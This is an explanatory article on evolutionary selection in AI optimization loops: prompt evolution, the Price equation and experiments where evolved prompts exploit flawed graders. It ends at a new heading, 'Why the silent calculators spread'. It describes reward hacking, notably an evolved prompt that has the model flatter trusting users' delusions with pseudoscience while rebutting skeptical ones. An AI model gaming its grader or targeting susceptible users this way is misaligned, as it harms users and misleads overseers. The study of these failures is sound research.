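# Evolved prompts, merged models and evolved programs as populations under selection

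## What makes an optimization loop a case of selection

One way to improve an AI system is much like animal breeding. Engineers keep a population of candidates, score each one on a test, copy the best scorers with small changes, discard the rest and repeat. The candidates may be prompts (the written instructions that steer a language model), sets of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), computer programs, or agents (models with tools and a task to carry out). Since Darwin, biologists have learned a lot about what such processes tend to produce, and much of this applies to AI, including the conditions under which these processes produce things nobody wanted.

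A company might want a prompt that makes a language model explain school physics clearly. In a simple version of the loop, it starts with twenty candidate prompts. The model answers the same fifty questions under each prompt, and a second model grades the answers from 0 to 1. A script then picks parents at random, giving prompts with higher grades a better chance, and asks a language model to rewrite each parent with some variation. The rewrites form the next generation. The script discards the old prompts or keeps them in an archive, from which it can still draw parents later.

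A process that repeats these steps is a selection loop. Its evaluator is whatever produces the score, which is a model here but can be a program or a person. The fitness function is the rule that turns a prompt's grade into its chance of leaving copies, while a prompt's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves. The mutation operator is whatever makes the changes, in this case the rewriting model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of language models as mutation operators to work by Lehman and colleagues in 2023 on evolving programs. Tools such as PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt apply evolutionary search to prompts. A prompt together with its chain of ancestors or descendants is a lineage. The grade is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants, which is pupils who understand physics.

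### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: variation (members of the population differ), differential fitness (different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates) and inheritance (parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too). While all three hold, he wrote, the population will evolve. Inheritance can work by any mechanism that produces a correlation between parent and offspring. Lewontin included cultural inheritance, so text that passes from one prompt to the next qualifies. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that populations of AI agents can meet the conditions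 too, and that inheritance requires only some resemblance between each version and the ones before it.

The easiest way to see what each condition does is to take it away.

Selection in an optimization loop requires heritable variation, meaning differences between members that their offspring tend to share. If a company runs a thousand instances of one model with the same weights and prompt, their scores will differ because language models choose their words partly at random. But deleting the bottom half and duplicating the top half leaves the company with the same thousand instances, because the luck of a good run does not pass to the copy. A group of identical instances therefore cannot evolve selfishness, however fiercely they compete. They may well behave selfishly if training gave the model that tendency, but then every instance has it, so deletion cannot make it more common. This argument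 no longer applies once instances carry differences that copying preserves, such as their own files of notes.

Without inheritance, the loop only samples new candidates repeatedly. If the rewriting model ignored the parent and wrote each prompt from scratch, a high-scoring prompt would have more offspring, but they would be no better on average than the offspring of other prompts. The problem is subtler for agents that learn while they work. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) distinguishes heritable learning, where the improved version passes to the next generation, from nonheritable learning, where only the starting point does. For example, if an agent discovers a trick halfway through a task, the next generation inherits it when the developer copies the agent's updated notes, but not when the developer copies only the original prompt.

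The third case is a population in which performance makes no difference to who gets copies. Such a population still changes, because some lineages die out by luck and rewriting continues to alter the text. Researchers sometimes create this case on purpose as a neutral control, which keeps inheritance and mutation but removes selection. It measures mutation bias, the change that comes from the mutation operator's own tendencies rather than from selection. Pilgrim and colleagues evolved prompts for agents doing five-digit arithmetic, and in their control the software removed two of the twenty agents at random each round and replaced them with rewrites of randomly chosen parents. Average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in 25 rounds. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it was large enough that without the control it could have been mistaken for an effect of selection.

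### One round and many rounds

Developers also use best-of-*n* sampling, a much simpler procedure that resembles selection. A system generates *n* answers to a question, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The winning answer isn't used to produce new ones, and the next question goes to the same model as before. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) compares such one-off filtering to a column of increasingly fine sieves, which lets small beads through to the bottom but never makes new ones. Selection becomes cumulative when each round starts from the results of the previous one.

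Arthur illustrates the difference with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each and must spell one particular phrase. Someone spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years on average to find it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait is about ten minutes, even if the letters have to come right in a fixed order. Adding people barely helps the random search. A billion people with a billion tries each can expect to hit a phrase of only about 12 letters. The example somewhat overstates the advantage of cumulative selection, because the lock registers every correct letter, whereas a half-right program may score no better than a wrong one. Experiments that compare evolution with independent sampling can measure the advantage in practice.

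The lock is a population of one, so strictly it does not meet Lewontin's conditions, which apply to populations. It does meet Arthur's broader conditions: its state varies, some states last longer than others, and each state's persistence resembles that of the states just before it. A developer who keeps a single prompt, tries one edit at a time and retains only the edits that raise the score follows the same process.

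Repetition also changes what selection can find. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the example of the eye, where selection makes the precursors more numerous and so gives the next useful mutation more places to occur. The same reasoning applies to unwanted results. Best-of-*n* will pick an answer that fools the grader if one is sampled, but the model must already produce such answers occasionally. A loop can keep part of a trick because it earns a few extra points, and add the rest in a later round.

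### Breeders' scores and bare survival

In the physics example, people chose the grader and wrote the fitness function, much as a pigeon breeder decides which birds to pair. In nature no one assigns fitness, which is just the number of descendants an organism leaves. Pilgrim and colleagues built something closer to the natural case. Their agents earned and spent currency, the bankrupt ones disappeared, and no rule specified which behavior to favor. Selection was still partly artificial, since the experimenters set the prices and drew replacements from the five most profitable agents.

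*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why the distinction matters. In the model, an agent produces several variants of itself each generation and keeps the one closest to an evaluator's target, but the target is wrong. The agent converges on it anyway, and producing more variants only gets it there faster. A rival lineage with the right behavior reproduces according to actual results and eventually outgrows the misled one. This correction can be extremely slow if the evaluator is only slightly wrong.

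Lo and Zhao's model assumes that success in the environment is the same as achieving the true goal, and it starts with some members that already behave correctly. It therefore doesn't establish that survival is generally the more reliable test. If survival depends on money, or on how hard an agent is to switch off, there is no reason to expect the surviving agents to do what people want.

### The Price equation

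Lewontin's conditions leave a gap. Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but offspring slightly shorter than themselves. There is variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, and yet average height may stay exactly where it was. An equation that George Price published in 1970 keeps track of both effects. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives, it reads:

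Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks a population average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is selection. Cov(w, z), the covariance between fitness and the trait, is positive if members with more of the trait leave more offspring, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two have no linear association. The second term is transmission. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its offspring, and E averages this over all parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring.

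The derivation is one line of algebra. Let q be the share of the old population that belongs to some type, z the average trait of that type, q′ the share of the new population that descends from it, and z′ the average trait of those descendants. The total change in the average trait is Σq′z′ − Σqz, which equals Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z). The first sum is the change due to shifts in the shares, with traits held at their old values, and the second is the change due to descendants differing from their ancestors, weighted by the new shares.

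The equation is only a rearrangement, so it holds for any two populations where one can say which members descend from which. Nowak and van Veelen have dismissed it as a tautology for that reason. Frank, who had earlier called it a mathematical tautology himself, replies that mathematics consists largely of writing the same thing in more revealing ways. Both sides have a point. The equation lets a researcher split an observed change into the part due to which members were copied and the part due to how copying changed the text. But it does not explain why some members had more offspring, and on its own it does not predict what happens several generations later.

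*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a consequence that matters a great deal for AI loops. If the trait is fitness itself and copying is exact, average fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. Variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall.

### An exploit among four prompts

Now suppose the company has four prompts. The grader gives three of them 0.6, which matches their true quality as a careful physics teacher would judge it. The fourth has the model end every explanation with a false assurance that textbook authors have checked it. This assurance raises the grader's score to 0.9, but it takes up space and makes the explanations a bit worse, so their true quality is 0.5.

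If each prompt is copied exactly and in proportion to its score, the exploiting prompt's new share is its old share times its score, divided by the average score. In the first generation that is 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.675, or one third.

| Generation | Exploiter's share | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.675 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.700 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 42.9% | 0.729 | 0.557 |
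| 3 | 52.9% | 0.759 | 0.547 |

The ratio of exploiting to honest prompts grows by a factor of 1.5 with each round of selection, which is 0.9 divided by 0.6. Without intervention, the mean score approaches 0.9 and the mean quality approaches 0.5.

The Price equation accounts for both columns. Copying is exact, so the transmission term is zero and only the covariance term remains. In the first generation the covariance between score and true quality is −0.0056, and dividing it by the mean score of 0.675 gives the fall of about 0.008 in mean quality. A single exploiter is enough to make the covariance negative, even though score and quality agree perfectly among the other prompts. Because fitness here is proportional to score, the result about variance guarantees that the mean score rises whatever the score measures. A rising score is therefore not by itself evidence that the prompts are improving.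 To measure the true quality shown in the last column, the company needs a held-out evaluation, a test of the intended task that the loop never used for selection.

These shares are averages for a large population. A loop that held only four prompts and drew four parents at random would lose the exploit by chance in the first generation about one time in five. A stricter fitness function that copied only the top scorer would make every prompt a copy of the exploiter in one generation.

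Language models do not copy exactly, and a model that rewrites the fourth prompt may well drop the sentence about textbook authors. Suppose rewriting removes the exploit from a fraction *m* of its carriers' offspring and never adds it to the offspring of other prompts. While the exploit is rare, the mean score is close to 0.6, so a carrier leaves about 1.5 times as many offspring as the average prompt, and a fraction 1 − *m* of them still carry the exploit. The exploit spreads only if 1.5(1 − *m*) is above 1, so *m* must be below one third.

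Even below that threshold, the exploiter does not take over completely. Its share settles at 1 − 3*m*, which is 70% if rewriting removes a tenth of the copies and 10% if it removes three tenths. If *m* is a quarter, the mix of the original four prompts does not change, because selection raises the exploiter's share from 25% to 33.3% and rewriting then removes a quarter of its copies, which returns it to 25%. As in the example of tall parents with short children, the two terms of the Price equation cancel, here at plus and minus 0.083.

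This calculation has long been standard in population genetics. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, shows that if mutation keeps producing an inferior type at rate μ, and that type has a reproductive disadvantage s, its frequency settles at μ/s. In the loop, the inferior type is the honest prompt. Its score is a third lower than the exploiter's, so its share settles at *m* divided by one third. Frank also describes a related error threshold, which means that longer sequences must be copied more accurately for selection to preserve them. An exploit that depends on a long passage of exact wording should therefore be harder to keep than one that fits in a short phrase.

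The figure of one third is specific to this example. If the false assurance had raised the score to just 0.66, the exploit would spread only if rewriting removed fewer than one copy in eleven. Mutation bias can also favor the exploit, because a rewriting model that tends to produce reassuring phrases will keep putting them back.

### Traits that come along for the ride

Selection on one trait often changes other traits that are correlated with it, even though they were not selected. Such a change is called a correlated response. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market in which agents paid for every token (roughly, a word fragment) they wrote but paid nothing for wrong answers. Token use fell from 309 to 160 per problem, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that wrote less got less arithmetic right, and this was equally true in the neutral control, so the link came from the model and not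 from the market.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. They treat each prompt-answer pair as a member of a population, and the factor by which training changes its probability as its fitness. The Price equation follows directly from these definitions. They then trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test, and estimates from the Price equation closely tracked the rise in this behavior.

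The paper calls this hitchhiking, although in this experiment the trait itself helped earn the reward, because following a hint that is right half the time is a decent strategy when there are only a handful of options. A simulation in the same paper, with 8,192 possible pairs, is cleaner because the trait has no effect on reward and only correlates with something that does. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no pair displayed the trait at the start, its frequency could not change, because Lewontin's first condition was not met.

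### Reward hacking and self-favoring behavior

The fourth physics prompt is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. Behavior is self-favoring if it promotes its carrier's gain, survival or copying at the expense of others or of the loop's purpose. Neither reward hacking nor self-favoring behavior requires intent. Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effect on propagation, and his examples include a parasitic fluke that drives ants up blades of grass, where cattle eat them. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents about the payment rule or gave them any feedback, but selection still occurred.

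The term "self-favoring" is useful only if the behavior itself secures the advantage, for instance by taking money from another agent, avoiding deletion or interfering with the choice of parents. A looser reading would also cover the fourth prompt, because its false assurance gets it copied and undermines the loop's purpose. But then every exploit that spreads would count as self-favoring, and finding such behavior in a loop would only mean finding a bad grader. The prompt's sentence about textbook authors does none of the things listed above. It spreads because of a quirk in the grader, and it would have no further effect on anyone if the company fixed the grader.

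Conversely, behavior can be self-favoring even when the evaluator has no flaw to exploit. For example, a loop might breed trading agents and score them on the money they make, because money is what their owner wants. An agent that cheats its trading partners makes real money, so its score is accurate, but its behavior is plainly self-favoring.

Reward hacking and self-favoring behavior therefore require different evidence. For reward hacking, one needs a gap between the proxy and a held-out evaluation, and some account of the flaw that produces the high score. For self-favoring behavior, one needs to know who gained and who lost. To show that selection favored this behavior, one needs further evidence that it becomes more common than in a neutral control. It should also stop spreading if the experimenter changes the rules so that it no longer benefits its carrier.

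## Prompts evolved against a flawed score

Prompts are the easiest case to study because offspring inherit text that anyone can read. The weights of the model that follows the prompt don't change, so if the prompts evolve to exploit their grader, the exploit should be somewhere in the text. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested this by giving GEPA, an evolutionary prompt optimizer from 2025, three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Two systems from 2023, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, evolve prompts with a simpler loop of the same kind.

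### EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder

EvoPrompt runs a standard genetic algorithm on text. *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search* (Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which half of the starting population comes from a list of ready-made prompts for a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and the other half are paraphrases of those prompts. The loop measures how well a model performs with each prompt on up to 200 labeled examples. It then draws parents by roulette wheel, in proportion to their scores, as in the four-prompt example. A language model combines two parents into one text (crossover) and rewrites the result. The original EvoPrompt then keeps the highest scorers among the old and new prompts.

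The wheel alone favors more accurate prompts only slightly. A prompt with 90% accuracy is 1.125 times as likely to become a parent as one with 80%. Most of the selection happens at the cut after each round, where even a tiny lead can decide which prompts survive.

Offspring in EvoPrompt inherit only wording from their parents. People write the instructions for the rewriting model, and these stay fixed. Grießhaber and colleagues say that such handwritten instructions often let hallucinations and other unwanted artifacts spread. They add a second language model that checks whether each rewrite followed its instructions and triggers another attempt if it did not. This should catch sloppy rewriting, but a prompt that exploits the score could easily pass.

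Promptbreeder, from Google DeepMind, also evolves the instructions for rewriting prompts. Each member of its population has task prompts and a mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting them. The loop picks two members at random, scores both on a batch of questions, and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Mutations can change the task prompts or the mutation prompt itself.

Mutation prompts are not scored directly. A useful one spreads because it belongs to the same member of the population as the task prompts it has improved. In principle, a mutation prompt that tended to produce exploits would spread the same way, so a lineage could inherit that prompt along with the exploits.

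### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the rewriting model information about why a prompt did badly, which EvoPrompt does not. It starts from a single system, which may contain several prompts, and splits the training examples into a feedback set and a validation set. In each round it picks a parent system and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set. It collects the model's reasoning, any tool calls, the scores and any written feedback from the evaluator, such as compiler errors. A language model reads all of this and rewrites one of the parent's prompts to fix what went wrong.

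If the new version beats its parent on the same batch, the loop runs it on the validation set, adds it to the pool and records its ancestry. Otherwise the loop discards it. GEPA can also combine two candidates that have learned different things. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

A prompt's score on a small batch of examples depends partly on luck, which its offspring do not inherit. If prompts differ in quality by less than their scores vary by chance, selection will mostly copy lucky prompts and make little progress. Validating each new candidate on more examples reduces the problem.

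A loop that always picks the prompt with the best average as the parent can get stuck refining one approach, so GEPA looks at each validation question separately. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and there are four questions, each scored 1 or 0:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
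| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

C never becomes a parent, because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. B can still be chosen because no other prompt solves question 4. GEPA chooses between A and B in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the top score, three for A and two for B. So B is the parent 40% of the time, although its average is no better than C's. This rule protects specialists, which can include prompts that fool the grader on a particular kind of question.

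GEPA's offspring inherit the full text of their parent's prompts, including the lessons that earlier rewrites added. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks, a model writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first document it found. The starting prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. The evolved prompt fills most of a page with advice, such as searching for the wider region if the first document covers only a small parish. It includes a sample query about the population of Madeira in 2011, presumably left over from a training question.

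In the four-prompt example, rewriting could only lose the exploit. GEPA's rewriting model receives the scores, so it can identify which answers earned a high reward and write the exploit into the prompt. Selection then only has to keep it. In the Price equation, a good part of the change may then come from the transmission term rather than from the covariance between trait and fitness.

*PREFPO*, a paper from the company Distyl AI, describes a loop in which a language model compares two prompts and explains its preference, and another model rewrites the losing prompt. The rewritten prompt then joins the pool. Because only the losers have offspring, any improvement from parent to offspring has to come from the rewriting.

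By 2026, researchers were using EvoPrompt as a baseline for newer methods and were still extending GEPA, for example in *GEPA-Curator* (2026), which improves prompts for agents. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) presents an AI assistant for software work that can run a version of GEPA from written instructions, which include a warning in capital letters not to reward hack or cheat. A warning like this may make the rewriting model less likely to add an exploit, but it doesn't change the score, so any exploit the model does add still has an advantage.

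### Three tasks with planted flaws

Biddulph and Carroll built three settings to test whether evolved prompts would explicitly describe the exploits they rely on. Each setting's reward function rewarded something a sensible developer would not want.

Hinted MMLU takes its questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Half the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, in some cases a fake script that appears to grade the model's response. The reward function rewards following the hint if there is one and answering correctly if there isn't. A model that knew every answer but ignored the hints would be rewarded on only half of the questions.

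In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about ideas that are false or speculative. The model also receives "memories" of each user's past conversations, which show that some users have followed AI advice without question while others tend to check it. The reward function gives credit for agreeing with the trusting users' false beliefs, but not with the skeptical users'. This imitates the risk that a model trained on user feedback will learn to flatter the users most susceptible to it.

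In Word Chain, a language model writes a series of words in which each neighboring pair forms a familiar phrase, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE. It must also criticize its own chain. Another language model grades both the chain and the criticism, so admitting a weak link can lower the score. This scoring rewards confident claims that every link is fine.

The researchers ran GEPA on each setting and also trained models with reinforcement learning on the same rewards. They checked whether GEPA's evolved prompt described the hacking strategy and whether the trained models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) mentioned it. They compared the two across a range of hacking rates, since a model that rarely hacks has little hacking to mention.

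In all three settings, the evolved prompts were more explicit about the exploit than reinforcement-learning models that hacked about as often. A clear majority of the prompts that led to frequent hacking spelled out the strategy. One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy instructs the model to search the user's history for signs of trust. If users consult doctors or lawyers, or check facts, the model should treat their suspicions as delusions and cite psychology. If they follow advice without review, it should confirm the suspicions and mention quantum effects or surveillance technology. The prompt's sample reply for users who check says there is no evidence of any tracking, while the one for users who don't says that "industrial surveillance is a documented reality."

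The models trained with reinforcement learning in this setting only sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's delusion. They very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting and skeptical users differently.

This result is striking, but the setup favored the prompts. One prompt has to contain the strategy for every user, while a chain of thought only has to cover the answer to one. Biddulph and Carroll also deliberately picked settings where a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing. They point out that hacking in coding tasks usually takes some planning, which tends to show up in the chain of thought. Evolved prompts would probably have a smaller advantage there.

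An evolved prompt also doesn't have to mention hacking that the model does anyway. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism even before any optimization, so there was no need for a prompt to tell it to. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by rewording the task to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. Every prompt ran on the same model, so selection could not act on the model's existing habits. Reading an evolved prompt can therefore show what the loop added to the model's behavior, but not what the model already did before optimization.

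All three settings reward a form of hacking, but none demonstrates self-favoring behavior. The advantage comes entirely from the reward function, as it does with the false assurance in the physics prompt.

### Taking the exploit out

Because the exploit was written in plain English, Biddulph and Carroll tried having a language model remove only the parts of each prompt that described reward hacking, which they call sanitizing. This generally lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate, and raised the true reward, their measure of what they wanted the model to do. The prompts kept legitimate advice, such as how to structure a response.

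Deleting instructions from an evolved prompt is a bit like knocking out a gene to see what it does. If deleting one set of instructions lowers the proxy reward and raises the true reward, those instructions must have been raising the proxy at the task's expense. A low true reward alone could just mean that the prompt was bad. The test depends on a separate measure of the true goal. Fresh questions would not have been enough if the same flawed reward function had graded them, because the exploit would have worked on those too.

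Sanitizing did not always remove the hacking completely. In a few cases, the language model deleted the main description of the exploit but left other text that still caused some hacking. The simplest leftovers were examples of the hacking behavior, but others were harder to spot. A prompt for the multiple-choice setting described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script." This made the model copy the answer from the fake grading script more often, even though the phrase doesn't tell it to cheat. In Targeted Sycophancy, a seemingly harmless rule about tone recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID," which tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Even with these leftovers, hacking was less common than with the original prompts.

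Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably catch these leftovers, because each run produces only one prompt to inspect. They may be right about prompts of a page or so, especially with the help of their automatic method for shortening prompts, which cuts text that does not contribute to the reward. In the sycophancy example, the shortened version keeps the rules for classifying users and drops those about bold type and headings, which had been copied along with other text without helping the prompt to score.

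A sanitized prompt would probably not stay clean if someone used it to start a new run with the same reward function, because the loop could rebuild the exploit from any trace left in the prompt. The developer would also need to fix the reward. Evolved prompts can help find its flaws, and Biddulph and Carroll suggest using them this way before training a model with reinforcement learning. The developer would fix Hinted MMLU by removing accidental hints from the questions, and Word Chain by removing the model's commentary before the grader sees the answer.

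### How well prompt evolution finds exploits

Easily inspected text is less useful if the loop misses exploits that reinforcement learning would find. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three settings, no evolved prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. They suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. GEPA also makes a few large edits, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in many small steps.

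GEPA closed part of the gap when it was given examples of a reinforcement-learning model's responses to the same task, even without that model's chain of thought. A developer with a trained model could therefore use prompt evolution to get a readable account of some of what the model learned.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used a version of EvoPrompt as a baseline in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated environments with rules resembling laws and regulations, where a model proposes strategies and a simulator scores the outcomes. Some environments used real regulations from before lawmakers closed a known loophole. With the same number of attempts, EvoPrompt rediscovered fewer of these loopholes than reinforcement learning did. Its overall coverage was about the same as best-of-*n* sampling's, but its earliest strategies matched known loopholes more often.

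In this test, cumulative selection sped up the search at first but took it no further than a single large round of sampling did. A language model acting as judge rated EvoPrompt's strategies as more severe but less feasible than those from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues explain that the strategies relied on institutional details the model had made up. If they are right, some of the strategies did not exploit anything real.

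These results seem to conflict with those of Agrawal and colleagues, who found that GEPA beat a common reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. But their tasks rewarded outcomes such as correct answers to math problems and multi-document questions, and they focused especially on cases where attempts are expensive. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) notes that in other studies simpler prompt search or changing the weights had advantages, depending on the task. He separates three possible reasons for such differences: how efficiently a method uses its attempts, how informative its feedback is, and what behavior it can reach at all. GEPA does well on the first two. Biddulph and Carroll's result suggests that it may fall short on the third, at least for exploits that are hard to describe.

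GEPA found all three of Biddulph and Carroll's exploits, and an exploit in a shared prompt can affect every later answer. Neither experiment shows that being weaker makes prompt evolution safe.

### When evolved prompts are unreadable

*PromptQuine*, the system in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), produces prompts that work well but make no sense. Biddulph and Carroll reason that any strategy GEPA learns has to be in the prompt, and that one would expect to find it there in plain English. That expectation does not hold for evolved prompts in general.

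PromptQuine starts with a prompt made of clear worked examples of a task. It mutates the prompt by deleting pieces of the text, keeps the shortened versions that perform best, and repeats the process for many generations. The resulting prompts are "gibberish" in both grammar and meaning, but on several tasks they match or beat prompts from leading automatic methods.

GEPA and PromptQuine both pass on text and select for a high score, and neither score rewards clarity. They differ in how they mutate prompts. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them, and language models normally write in sentences. PromptQuine deletes words, which has no tendency to produce readable sentences. Readability in GEPA is therefore a product of mutation bias, and it could disappear if someone changed the rewriting model. Similarly, Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable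 prompt from GEPA and don't expect one unless someone specifically trains the rewriting model to produce it.

PromptQuine shows that selection can find text that strongly affects a model but that people cannot interpret. If PromptQuine's score had a flaw, a reviewer could not rely on reading the prompts to find it. The system is not evidence of hidden reward hacking, because its prompts scored well by helping the model with the task. They also consist of worked examples rather than instructions, so they would not have stated a strategy in any case.

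Even readable prompts can be hard to review. Distyl AI's *PrefPO*, the company's own account of its work, reports that TextGrad, a popular optimizer, produced prompts of roughly 10,000 characters on some tasks, and that more than a third of the text in some prompts from another optimizer, MIPROv2, was repetitive. Wahi points out that people can read an instruction and still be unable to predict its effects. A single line may change a model's behavior a great deal, while a long addition may change almost nothing. Anyone can understand the "logic engine" sentence, for example, but few people would guess that it makes a model cheat.

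Allowing only small edits to a prompt has limited benefit for a company, because the rule restricts only how much the text changes. The company cares about how much the behavior changes, and it would have to measure that directly. Prompts still have practical advantages over weights, because people can compare versions line by line and restore an old one.

### What planted flaws leave open

Biddulph and Carroll planted the flaws in their reward functions, so they knew what to look for. This let them measure hacking accurately and check whether a prompt described the right exploit. But their results can't show how often ordinary graders have flaws that prompt evolution would find.

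The planted flaws were also large. In Hinted MMLU, a model with perfect knowledge could double its reward by following the hints. By the rule from the four-prompt example, such an exploit can spread even if rewriting removes it from nearly half of the copies, but one that adds only 1% to the score cannot spread if rewriting removes it from more than about one copy in a hundred. These figures are only a rough guide because GEPA does not choose parents in proportion to their average scores, but small flaws should still be harder for a loop to exploit consistently.

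Rare flaws in a score are harder for the rewriting model to notice. If half of all examples contain a hint, a batch of ten will almost certainly include one. If the flaw affects one example in a hundred, about nine batches in ten will not include it. A long run would eventually encounter it, but the rewriting model might see just one oddly high score and have little reason to build a strategy around it. Such an exploit might enter the prompt as a vague preference for certain words, closer to the leftovers in the sanitized prompts than to the explicit instructions in Targeted Sycophancy. Biddulph and Carroll may have seen exploits spelled out in the prompts partly because those exploits were obvious.

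Some evidence comes from loops where no one planted a flaw. Distyl AI reports that optimizers produced prompts that gamed the evaluation criteria instead of meeting them, and Wahi mentions a prompt in production that adopted its judge's favorite vocabulary. So prompts can exploit a score even without a planted flaw, but these cases don't show how common the problem is.

It is also unclear how much selection contributed to the hacking in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment. They designed their comparison with reinforcement learning to test readability. A neutral control could settle this by giving GEPA the same feedback but having it accept new prompts at random. If exploits became just as common, they would come from the rewriting model, and stricter selection against hacking would do little to reduce them.

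## Prompts selected by payoff in simulated markets and games

Nobody has run that neutral control for GEPA, but Pilgrim and colleagues built one into their market of arithmetic agents, which used bankruptcy instead of a grader for selection.

### Two markets for arithmetic

The twenty agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a task). Every run began with twenty rewrites of one plain prompt. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and neither they nor the rewriting model was told about the market. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

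Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and let them write as much as they liked. The other, the token market already described, charged one unit per token. When an agent went bankrupt, a rewrite of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors replaced it.

At first, an agent with the average accuracy of 37% lost about 215 units a round in the market with fines, and one that wrote the average 309 tokens lost about 209 in the market with a token charge. At those rates, either would go bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens in the second.

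| | Fines for errors | Charge per token | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

By the last round, the average agent was making about 70 units a round under the fines but still losing 60 in the token market, which helps explain why more agents failed there.

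The lineages show how strong selection was. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. That never happened in the neutral control, which replaced agents at almost the same rate, so turnover alone can't explain the shared ancestry.

The evolved prompts are easy to read. Under the fines, they include phrases such as "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step." Prompts from the token market include "You are a silent calculator," "Silence is mandatory" and "Do not write a single word." The rewriting model had the same instructions in both markets, which were only to vary the prompts. The difference between rigor and silence must therefore come from which prompts each market selected for it to copy.

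### What the neutral control rules out

Under the fines, answers grew from 312 to 443 tokens, a statistically significant rise. But answers also got longer in the control, and by the last round the two groups did not differ significantly in length. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute only three of the four changes to selection: the rise in accuracy under the fines and the falls in accuracy and token use under the token charge.

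The evidence for the rise in accuracy is the weakest of the three. Accuracy also rose in the control, by about half as much. But the control replaced agents nearly three times as often, which gave the rewriting model more chances to change the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that mutation bias accounts for half of the rise under the fines.

The rise in the control was not significant after correction for the paper's twelve comparisons, but it would have been if it were the only comparison. It therefore seems likely that mutation was biased toward longer, more careful answers. If so, selection in the token market acted against that bias, and the fall in accuracy there understates the effect of selection.

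Mutation bias can also make a population more uniform. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure the chain had already visited. A conventional operator that swaps in random code did not converge this way. So if the prompts in a loop grow alike, that does not show that selection favored what they have in common.

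### Why the silent calculators spread

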